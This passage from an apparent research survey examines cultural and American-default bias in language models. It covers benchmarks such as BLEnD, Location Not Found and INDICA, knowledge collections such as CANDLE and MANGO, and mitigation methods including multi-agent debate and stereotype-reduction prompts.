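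They also tested knowledge that should hold everywhere by asking models whether statements such as "Water freezes into ice when cooled" are true in a given country. GPT-4 labeled 87% or 88% of them true, whichever country the question named. LLAMA2-7B, a much smaller model from Meta, labeled 43% true for the United States but only 26% to 32% for the other countries.

When the prompt required the models to pick the one country where such a statement was most likely to be true, they chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. The researchers excluded replies that refused to choose. Because the models could name only one country, the result does not show that they considered the statement false in Kenya.

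The language of the question also mattered. GPT-4 did worse on questions about Kenya when asked in Swahili (45%) than in English, and worse on India in Hindi (70%), but slightly better on China in Chinese and on Iran in Persian. Shen and colleagues concluded that asking in a country's own language usually doesn't help.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) revises that conclusion with results from about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separates a model's general skill in a language from its access to local knowledge through that language. Suppose that switching from English to Swahili lowers a model's score by 10 points on general questions but only 4 on questions about Kenya. Swahili would then give the model better access to Kenyan knowledge, though its total score would still be higher in English. The study found this local-language advantage almost everywhere.

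### When the question names the country

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a competition, is the widest recent test of everyday knowledge. It extended an earlier test, BLEnD, from 16 countries and regions to more than 30 combinations of language and place. At least five local people answered each question, such as when people there usually have dinner. Competing systems then either wrote a short answer or chose from four options.

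The organizers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, without specially preparing it. The table gives its accuracy on short answers for some of the newly added places.

| Place | Asked in English | Asked in a local language |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 85.2% | 80.8% (Mandarin) |
| France | 67.4% | 78.6% (French) |
| Philippines | 61.2% | 64.4% (Tagalog) |
| Ireland | 60.0% | 41.0% (Irish) |
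| Sweden | 59.0% | 61.6% (Swedish) |
| Japan | 54.0% | 66.4% (Japanese) |
| Sri Lanka | 47.4% | 38.6% (Tamil) |
| Morocco | 43.4% | 31.2% (Arabic) |

Scores aren't consistently higher for Western countries, since GPT-4.1 did about as well on the Philippines as on Sweden. On the older questions, though, it scored 80.2% for the United States and 42.2% for Ethiopia, both in English. Part of such gaps may come from the automatic scoring, which accepts only close matches to the wording of the local answers. When people checked one system's Persian answers by hand, they rated it 18 points higher than the automatic scorer had.

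GPT-4.1 did much better on the multiple-choice questions, averaging 92.7% on the new places. It scored 99.2% for both Ecuador and Bulgaria, 90.3% for Australia and 84.9% for Morocco. The wrong options represent other countries' answers, so a model can often rule them out without being able to produce the right answer itself. Smaller models still show a wide gap between countries in this format. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, scored about 85% for the United States and 55% for Ethiopia on the older questions, even when given relevant documents.

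High scores on the older questions may be misleading. A system built on GPT-5.2 answered 94% to 100% of the older short-answer questions correctly for every place, including Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria. It averaged 59.5% on the new questions, the same as GPT-4.1. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on it. The new questions are therefore a better measure of what models have learned about everyday life.

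Newer models still fail to answer many local questions. *MSQA*, published in July 2026, uses questions that people wrote in their own languages instead of translating them from English. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7 out of 100, GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.8. GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 44.5 to 66.5 across the eleven languages. Most models scored higher on beliefs and values than on social norms, which are closer to what ATOMIC stores.

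*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with survey answers from 90 societies. The models predicted differences between societies, but these were smaller than the differences in the survey. Asking in the local language removed 22% to 69% of this shortfall, but the added differences weren't consistently more accurate. Because most of the people surveyed were students, the researchers also asked the models to predict students' answers specifically, which made little difference.

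Naming a country in a prompt also signals that culture is relevant, and ordinary requests often lack that signal. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues argue in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) that recognizing a norm and applying it are separate abilities. Results from ten leading models in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) support this. The models recognized local sensitivities 83.2% of the time when researchers asked about them directly, but only 49.9% of the time when the same sensitivities came up within a larger task. Every model did worse in the second case.

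Models may also fail to adapt their answers to hints about the user's country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested models on units of measurement and currencies in conversations that ranged from no hint to "I am from [country]". The models could often work out where the user came from but still did not use this in their answers.

### When the question names no country

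Questions that don't specify a country, like FORK's questions about food, test which country a model assumes. For *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues wrote 44 such questions about laws, dates, measurements and similar facts, including one about the emergency number. They had the questions translated into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 countries and regions. They tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

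Their measure of American bias covers the 11 languages other than English:

US bias = (share of replies that include the American answer) − (share of local answers that match the American one)

The subtraction allows for coincidences. For example, the legal drinking age in the data is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so replying "21" to an Indonesian question doesn't show bias. On average, 50% of replies included the American answer, and coincidence would explain 26%, so the bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

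A question in Korean or Indonesian is unlikely to come from an American, so these replies are hard to justify as guesses about the user's nationality. But the score combines several kinds of reply, and some are more harmful than others.

| What the reply did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | asked in Korean for the phone code, listed those of South Korea, the United States and Japan |
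| Preferred an answer that fits the United States and some other countries | 8.7% | asked in Spanish for the emergency number, gave 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain |
| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American one |
| Compared the local answer with the American one | 1.4% | asked in Spanish about verb forms, added a comparison with English |

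Only the 6.5% closely resemble COMET's "dial 911", which gives users outside the United States only an American answer. A user in Seoul who receives three phone codes, each labeled with its country, is only slightly worse off.

The bias was also larger for questions about government, infrastructure and language (0.23 to 0.30) than for questions about leisure and culture (0.07). Most of the test's evidence of bias therefore concerns official facts, while FORK and ATOMIC deal mainly with habits.

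Mor-Lan and colleagues next compared models before and after instruction tuning and found more American bias in the tuned version in every model family. Tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. A longer list has more chances to include the American answer, so much of the increase in bias may reflect a change in style. The lists could still favour the United States, and calculating the same score for another large country, such as China, would show whether they do.

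Models still gave some wrong American answers when the question named the country. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, American answers tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. The more accurate models could still have given fewer wrong American answers overall. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 90% while the American share of errors doubles from 10% to 20%, American errors fall from 3% of all answers to 2%.

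For questions in English, models favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, defaulted to both American and British culture. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 33.1% of its answers to prompts that named no culture fitted the United States best and 26.9% fitted Britain best. The study could also often use the model's internal activity to identify which country a statement described, so the model had information about other countries that it didn't use by default.

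Not every model defaults to the United States. *CulTrace* (2025) examined which countries' names could be read from models' internal activity while they answered questions about everyday life. The country that most often came up by mistake was the United States in a small Gemma model and Japan in a small Llama model. This internal activity may not match the answers that users see.

Values show a similar pattern to customs. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave an international values survey to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. When the prompt named no culture, most models' answers were closest to those of the United States. When it named one, seven of the eight moved towards it, though they had trouble matching Japan and China. Two of the eight models came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so a model's country of origin doesn't guarantee that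 its answers will match that country's values.

### India as five regions

These tests mostly treat a country as one culture. Madhusudan and colleagues designed their Indian survey, INDICA, to check whether that is reasonable. They took its eight subjects, such as food, education and traffic, from an anthropological classification. The researchers wrote example questions, used GPT-4 to draft questions from them, and edited the drafts. Each of the 25 participants had spent most of their life in the region they answered for.

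People within at least one region agreed on an answer to 515 of the 611 questions, which gave 1,630 regional answers. All five regions agreed with each other 39.4% of the time. Pairs of regions agreed more often, from 60.1% for the south and east to 68.3% for the north and centre. Answers about festivals varied most, and only two of the 109 festival questions had a single national answer.

People within a region often disagreed too. In the east, at least four of the five participants agreed on only 54% of the 515 questions. Repeating the survey in a smaller country would help show how much of the variation between regions is actually variation between individuals. The participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform, so they may resemble one another more than Indians in general do. Even so, a model that gives one answer for all of India will often be wrong for part of it.

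Madhusudan and colleagues then tested eight models in English. In the first test, each question named the region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Gemini 3 Flash compared the models' answers with the participants' answers.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 65.8% | 14.5% |
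| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 16.2% | 68.4% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.9% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% |

The first column partly measures brevity, although the researchers emphasize its low scores and read them as a lack of regional knowledge. A reply that added anything substantial to the participants' answer counted as only partly correct. In a sample of 100 partly correct replies from Claude, 89 had simply said too much. Claude and Gemini gave the fewest fully correct replies and also the fewest incorrect ones, while Qwen gave the most of both. All eight models were about equally accurate on every region.

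The questions in the second test did not name a region. The test used 79 questions whose answers differed across at least three regions, and each model chose among those answers 30 times, with the options in random order. A model with no regional bias would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time.

| Region | Share of choices, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
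| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
| East | 13.3–18.9% |
| West | 12.9–17.7% |

All eight models favoured the centre and north of India. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that this is because Hindi, the main language there, dominates Indian text on the web and Hindi films dominate India's image abroad. They report that the preference is highly significant for every model, but 30 replies to one question are not independent evidence. With only 79 questions, a region's share could easily be off by four or five percentage points by chance. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions. The preference is plausible, but a larger set of questions might show it to be considerably stronger or weaker.

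The models were about equally accurate on all five regions when the question named one, but their answers favoured two of the regions when it named none.

### Whether the gap is closing

The best evidence of progress comes from questions that name a place. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered about half of GeoMLAMA's questions on Kenya and Iran. Two years later, GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least 77% of BLEnD's multiple-choice questions for every country, though these were different questions and some may have been in its training data. On *MSQA*, which allows a fairer comparison, GPT-5.5 scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, in all eleven languages, and the gap between the best and worst language shrank from 24 points to 22. At that rate, closing the gap would take many more versions.

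More text and larger models should keep helping with such questions, and developers have released stronger models since these tests. But short answers about Morocco or Sri Lanka were still far less accurate than those about Singapore, and the newest models in the survey of 90 societies still understated how much societies differ.

There is much less evidence of progress on questions that name no place. Mor-Lan and colleagues found more American bias in larger models than in smaller ones. Longer lists of answers may explain part of this difference, but their results don't suggest that the bias disappears as models improve.

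More knowledge might not remove the bias, however. The question "What is the emergency number?" doesn't indicate where the user is, so even a model that has learned every country's number has to guess, list several numbers or ask where the user is. More knowledge makes a list more complete, but the choice between these responses depends on how developers train the model to deal with missing information. Raters who live in the United States might well prefer the short reply "911" to being asked where they are, and preference training would then reward the guess.

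General models have an advantage over COMET because they can label each answer with its country, as the reply about phone codes did. COMET's format did not allow that. But the comparison is indirect, since FORK tested older models on food in English, and Mor-Lan and colleagues measured American bias mainly on official facts in other languages. Giving current models FORK's 31 underspecified questions and letting them reply freely would show more directly whether they still assume an American restaurant.

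## Attempts to correct the bias

Researchers have tried to correct the bias by collecting text about customs missing from models, having local people write data, and changing how models answer questions. Most of this work adds knowledge but does less to change the default answers models give when the user doesn't mention a country.

### Collecting customs from web pages

CANDLE, the collection that supplied GD-COMET's cultural text, comes from ordinary English web pages. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues built it by searching the web collection C4 for statements about 386 groups (*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, 2022). Of these groups, 286 are cultures in the usual sense, made up of 272 places (countries, world regions and US states) and 14 religions. The other 100 are occupational groups, such as firefighters and lawyers.

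The search had six steps. The numbers here are for food in 196 countries, starting from 8 billion sentences on all subjects.

1. A program kept the sentences that mention a country or its people, about 300 million.
2. Hand-written rules kept general statements, such as "Germans like their currywurst", and dropped personal ones, such as "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". This left 13 million.
3. A version of BART estimated the probability that each sentence implies "This text is about food". The researchers kept a sentence if this was at least 0.5 and if no unwanted subject, such as politics, scored above 0.3. This left 769,000.
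4. A program sorted sentences with similar meanings into 42,000 clusters, and GPT-3 summarized the larger ones in one sentence each.
5. The program picked out terms that appear in more than 60% of a cluster's sentences, such as the name of a dish.
6. It ranked the clusters and removed noise, such as restaurant advertisements and German shepherds. About 8,800 clusters remained.

For all groups and subjects together, CANDLE has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 clusters.

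Mechanical Turk workers rated samples for plausibility from 0 to 2. CANDLE's summaries averaged 1.50 for the United States, China, India, Germany and France, compared with 1.32 for the answers in Acharya and colleagues' survey. In a sample from all 196 countries, CANDLE's summaries averaged 1.25, about the same as statements that GPT-3 wrote without any web text (1.26). English pages may be less reliable about countries their writers know less well, though the two CANDLE samples also had different mixes of subjects.

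These ratings are weak evidence. Agreement among the workers was low, with a kappa of about 0.25. Workers who didn't know a custom were instructed to look it up on the web, where they could have found the same pages that CANDLE drew on.

In a more useful test, GPT-3 answered 500 quiz questions about customs and occupations. It got 77.0% right by itself and 81.4% when the prompt included the two CANDLE statements most similar to the question. Adding statements that GPT-3 had written earlier lowered the score to 75.4%, so the improvement came from CANDLE's content, not just from a longer prompt. GD-COMET's results also suggest this content helps.

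*LLMs as Cultural Archives* objects that most cultural collections are in English, although many nuances are easier to express in local languages. CANDLE's method adds to this problem because it favours the way outsiders write. If a woman in Nairobi blogged about how her mother stirs ugali, the first two steps would discard her sentence because it doesn't mention Kenya and describes a personal experience. A tourist's sentence that Kenyans eat ugali with their hands would pass both. The researchers give "the Chinese use chopsticks to eat their food" as an example of a statement worth keeping, but few people in China would have a reason to write it.

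Nobody has counted how many of CANDLE's sentences come from outsiders, but C4 records each page's URL, so a researcher could make a rough estimate.

### Asking a language model for its knowledge

A language model is trained on far more text than CANDLE contains, so researchers can prompt it for customs directly. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* and called the result MANGO.

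Each prompt contained five pairs of example statements and either a concept or a culture. Given "chopsticks", GPT-3.5 described how different cultures regard them. When the prompt named Japan, it contrasted Japan with other places, for example by stating that tipping is uncommon in Japan but expected in the United States. The researchers began with about 20,000 concepts and the 286 places and religions from CANDLE, then repeated the process with the new concepts and cultures GPT-3.5 mentioned. After they removed vague statements and merged similar ones, MANGO had 167,000 statements about 11,000 cultures.

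The whole process took less than five hours and cost $112, or about a fifteenth of a cent per finished statement. Paying workers to write ATOMIC-2020's triples cost roughly a hundred times as much per triple. Mechanical Turk workers rated MANGO slightly above CANDLE for cultural relevance (1.53 against 1.42 out of 2) and for avoiding stereotypes (1.61 against 1.54).

A developer can add cultural statements like those in MANGO to a chatbot's prompt. In *Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge*, Nguyen (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a prompt about a dinner in Tokyo that cost 8,000 yen and a plan to leave 10,000. The response praised the generous tip. When the prompt included a statement that tipping can be considered rude in Japan, the response advised paying only the bill. GPT-3.5 had generated facts like this one for MANGO, so it could already produce the knowledge but didn't apply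 it here until the prompt included it.

The average benefit was smaller than this example suggests. When GPT-3.5 wrote 100 conversations between people from different cultures, raters preferred the version with MANGO's statements 44.7% of the time and the one without them 40.7% of the time; the rest were ties. In a separate test of single replies, CANDLE and MANGO both scored 46.0%, so MANGO's better ratings and larger size made no overall difference in that test.

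MANGO also reproduces some of the imbalance it was meant to correct. The United States has 9,097 statements, about twice as many as Japan (4,597) and more than any other country. "Middle Eastern countries" as a group have 1,059. Asking for contrasts probably contributes, because a model prompted to compare Japan with another place will often use the United States.

Readers can't check MANGO's statements against a source page, as they can with CANDLE's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI hasn't documented GPT-3.5's training text, so nobody can tell which cultures it covers poorly.

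### The Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph

CANDLE and MANGO store single facts, but many customs are sequences of actions. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* introduced the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph in January 2026. The graph uses ATOMIC's if-then format and links the statements into chains. In an Indonesian example, someone who wants breakfast finds *soto ayam*, a chicken soup, and then orders from a *warung*, a small food stall.

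The researchers chose five countries and 65 subjects, such as wedding gifts and mourning clothes. GPT-4o wrote if-then statements about each subject, filled in the steps between the two halves of a statement, and continued from the end of the statement. After three rounds, the graph had 37,363 statements in English. For every country except England, they repeated the process in a local language, which produced another 16,709 statements.

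The same two people from each country rated a sample of the statements in both languages. A statement is "specific" if it is particular to the country rather than true almost everywhere. A chain is "coherent" if the whole chain makes sense.

| Country and language | Specific | Correct | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| China, English | 80.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% |
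| China, Chinese | 59.1% | 85.2% | 59.9% |
| Egypt, English | 56.9% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4% | 82.8% | 89.9% |
| Japan, English | 72.7% | 88.3% | 42.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0% | 81.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

The researchers had expected models to do better in local languages. They conclude that models represent cultural commonsense best in English, probably because they have less training text in other languages.

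GPT-4o may write worse in some languages. That could explain the differences in correctness, but it fits the much larger differences in specificity less well. If it were the only cause, both scores should fall together. But in Indonesian, correctness fell by 10 points while specificity rose slightly, and in Chinese, correctness fell by less than 2 points while specificity fell by 22.

Reporting bias is another possible explanation. People writing about Egypt in English tend to mention what sets it apart, while people writing in Arabic take this for granted and describe ordinary life, much of which is similar elsewhere. The English-language statements about England were the most often correct but among the least specific, which fits this explanation. Arabic is a special case because people in many countries write it, so a custom described in Arabic is likely to hold outside Egypt too.

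If so, the Arabic statements may be more useful for commonsense models. To infer what someone in Cairo will do after work, a program needs information about typical behaviour there, whether or not people in London behave the same way. The specificity scores don't measure how typical a custom is, and they come from only two people per country and a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced.

The researchers next added statements from the graph to the prompts of 12 smaller models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on IndoCulture and ArabCulture, two sets of multiple-choice questions about local customs, each with three options. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for questions in English.

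| Added to the prompt | IndoCulture | ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|
| MANGO statements | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| Graph statements in English | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| Graph statements in Indonesian or Arabic | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Graph chains in English | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Graph chains in Indonesian or Arabic | +1.2 | −1.2 |

The local-language versions did slightly better here, although the English ones had received higher ratings. The English statements did slightly better when the questions were in Indonesian. When the questions were in Arabic, every kind of addition lowered the average.

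The averages also hide large differences between models. Arabic statements raised one model's score on ArabCulture from 49.3% to 59.6% but lowered another's from 57.3% to 42.9%. Without added statements, half of the models had scored close to 33%, the level of guessing. One likely reason for the poor results is that ArabCulture covers 13 countries and the graph covers only one of them, so a question about Morocco might come with a statement about Egypt.

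The graph helped more with short stories. Two judges per country rated English stories by one small model, Llama 3.1, for how accurately they reflected local customs. When the model was given a chain from the graph, the average rating rose by 1.4 points out of 10, and Egypt's rose from 6.3 to 8.7. Arabic stories by the same model didn't improve.

### Writing data with local people

People wrote the questions in IndoCulture and ArabCulture, so neither uses English web text or language models as a source. Indonesia, like India, has regional differences that a single national label would hide, and IndoCulture can represent them because it covers eleven provinces. ArabCulture is in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that Arab countries share, so one test can serve the 13 countries it covers, but it leaves out the dialects people speak at home.

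The main obstacle is scale. For a smaller Japanese dataset, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, paid four people in Japan 6,000 yen each to check 72 question templates, and dropped six. The researchers wrote the templates themselves, so checking alone cost about 330 yen, or roughly two dollars, per template. Checking all of MANGO's statements at that rate would cost more than $300,000 and require reviewers from thousands of cultures.

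A cheaper method is to have a model write the statements and local people check them. Reviewers of the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph had lived in their country for at least ten years and had parents from there. They judged about 2,900 statements, or 5% of the total. Reviewers can reject false statements, but customs the model omitted will stay missing unless the researchers also ask what was left out.

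IndoCulture and ArabCulture are also tests, so they can reveal gaps in a model's cultural knowledge but don't correct them. Developers could train on the questions, as may have happened with BLEnD, but high scores on them would then be weak evidence of that knowledge. Correcting the models would take a separate and much larger set of training data.

### Changing the answer at the time of use

The simplest remedy is to name the country in the question, which needs no new data. It works when the model has the relevant knowledge but would otherwise default to another country, as with the DeBERTa models on FORK. But users have to know that the answer depends on the country, and someone who has always dialled 911 may not realize that emergency numbers differ between countries.

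A model could instead ask which country the user means. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the default answer fits the user, L the harm of a wrong answer and c the cost of an extra question. Asking is better than guessing when

(1 − p) × L > c

A model can guess when to serve soup because a wrong guess does little harm. A wrong guess about a medicine's local brand name could be serious enough to justify asking the user, even if the model has a 95% chance of being right. In an emergency, a wrong guess is also serious, but asking causes a harmful delay, so a short list of emergency phone numbers labelled by country is probably better than guessing or asking. Models can also use clues in the conversation, although they often fail to act on the clues they recognize.

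Asking a question in another language doesn't reliably remove cultural bias. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking in Chinese moved answers towards East Asian customs instead of making them neutral.

One proposed remedy is a debate among five copies of a model, each given a different persona: Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern or South Asian. All five answer the question, read one another's answers and revise their own to find common ground. The model then combines the revised answers into one reply. In one example, ordinary models suggested hotpot or roast chicken, while the debate also produced ugali and *mansaf*, a Jordanian dish of lamb and rice.

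Tan and colleagues tested this on questions about everyday life, 100 in English and 100 in Chinese. Eight language models judged whether each reply favoured a culture. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's English replies that the judging models considered unbiased.

| Judge | Direct answer | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 21.0% |
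| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 54.0% |
| Mistral | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| GLM4 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 51.0% | 77.0% |
| Average | 47.6% | 57.6% |

All of the improvement comes from the ratings of four judges, and the largest gain came from GPT-4o judging its own replies. The judges also applied different standards for bias, with GLM4 accepting nearly every direct answer and Llama only a tenth of them. In a separate evaluation, judges with cultural personas voted on each reply, and the unbiased share rose from 69% to 86%, counting ties involving "no bias" as unbiased.

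The personas seem to matter more than the debate. An ordinary debate without them averaged 39.5%, below the direct answers.

This test counts a reply as unbiased if it doesn't favour a culture, so a list of five regional dishes could pass even if one of the descriptions were wrong. The approach suits open questions such as what to cook for a party, but a user who needs one local fact would still have to name the place. The approach also requires 11 model replies instead of one. None of the five personas represents Latin America, and a single persona represents all of Africa.

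### When reducing stereotypes hides customs

Developers also try to stop models from stereotyping people. This can conflict with teaching models about customs, because stereotyping and applying knowledge of customs both involve drawing conclusions about someone from limited information. Removing stereotyped triples made COMET less accurate about nations, and Yamamoto and colleagues looked for a similar effect in newer models.

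The Japanese test SOBACO pairs questions that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki work at the same place, and the question is who is older. If the sentence that differs is about Sato being bad with computers, the right answer is "unknown", and choosing Sato reflects a stereotype about age. If it is about Sato reaching retirement age before Suzuki, the right answer is Sato. Other pairs concern gender or rank. In those about rank, a deep bow, for example, indicates who is senior.

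For the stereotype questions, the researchers calculated

bias score = (stereotyped answers − answers that reverse the stereotype) / all valid answers

Researchers tested ten models with an ordinary prompt and with four prompts meant to reduce bias. The mildest of the four only included a warning against biased answers. In another, the model answered once and was then told to answer again without stereotypes.

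When a prompt reduced the bias score, accuracy on Japanese customs usually fell too, by up to 75% of its original value. Across all models and prompts, the change in bias had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the change in accuracy on Japanese customs, but only 0.03 with the change in accuracy on general commonsense questions, such as which city is the capital of the United States.

The models' use of "unknown" explains much of the loss. The table shows the share of questions they answered this way, first with the ordinary prompt and then when they had to answer again. "Unknown" is the right answer to every stereotype question but to only about 2% of the questions about customs.

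| Model | Stereotype questions | Custom questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 58.2% → 94.0% | 25.1% → 83.9% |
| Swallow 70B, instruction-tuned | 49.7% → 84.3% | 23.6% → 67.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% → 46.9% | 7.0% → 46.3% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 79.4% → 83.3% | 17.1% → 22.5% |

Most of the models became cautious in all their answers. After the second prompt, Llama could have answered at most about 18% of the custom questions correctly, down from 53%. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so Llama kept whatever it had learned about bowing and retirement but didn't use it in its answers.

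DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before answering, distinguished the two kinds of question much better even with the ordinary prompt. It also had the highest accuracy on customs, at 66.6%. A model may therefore be able to avoid stereotypes without becoming less accurate on customs if it can work out whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

The researchers also fine-tuned the Swallow model on 7,410 questions from BBQ, an English test about stereotypes common in the United States. Bias fell again, and so did accuracy on customs. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model may have lost some knowledge.

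SOBACO has only 33 situations of each kind, which the researchers expanded into 11,952 questions by varying names, wording and the order of the options. Every question also offers "unknown" as an answer, so an overly cautious model can easily choose it. In ordinary conversation, the same caution might produce a vague reply.

### Replacing ignorance with stereotype

A model that has learned nothing about Chinese clothing will probably answer with jeans and T-shirts, which many people in China do wear. A model that uses CANDLE can mention red wedding dresses, white clothes at funerals, opera costumes and the yellow once reserved for emperors. These answers are more specific, but a model that relied on them would misdescribe what people wear on an ordinary street in Shanghai.

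CANDLE's ranking encourages this. One of its four scores measures how distinctive a statement is:

distinctiveness = log(N / n)

N is the number of sentences about a subject across all countries, and n is the number that make a similar claim about any country. Suppose there are 100,000 sentences about food. If 5,000 say that people somewhere eat chicken, the score for chicken is log 20, or 3.0. If 50 mention ugali, its score is log 2,000, or 7.6. Kenyans might eat both equally often, but ugali would still score much higher. The ranking also favors claims that appear frequently, but this helps common habits only if people write about them.

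MANGO's prompts encourage a similar exaggeration because they call for contrasts. One example given to GPT-3.5 to imitate describes cars as important in the United States and Germany but a luxury in "poorer countries", which generalizes about billions of people.

Raters can prefer replies with added cultural detail even when the detail makes them no more plausible. In one test conversation, Ali, a Tunisian visitor, plans to celebrate his birthday in Tokyo with his friend Hiroshi. GPT-3.5 on its own had Hiroshi suggest drinks and a night out in Shibuya. When given a MANGO statement about symbolic rituals and traditional ceremonies on Japanese birthdays, it had him propose praying at a shrine and having their fortunes told. All three raters preferred the second reply overall, although a night out is at least as plausible for two friends in Tokyo. The raters came from Mechanical Turk, so few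 of them could have judged the replies' plausibility from experience.

Local judges found some stereotypes in the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph too. For each country except England, two judges read 30 statements about weddings and death in each language. They considered 20% of the Japanese-language statements about Japan overgeneralized or stereotypical, compared with 8.3% of the English ones. The share was 5% or less for the other countries and zero for China in both languages. The samples are small, but they suggest that using the local language doesn't prevent stereotypes.

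More cultural text can make a model's answers more specific without making them more typical. To check for this, researchers could ask local judges whether a custom exists and how many of the people they know follow it. A collection that stored those answers with the place and age group would let a model mention a shrine as one possibility and still suggest Shibuya first.
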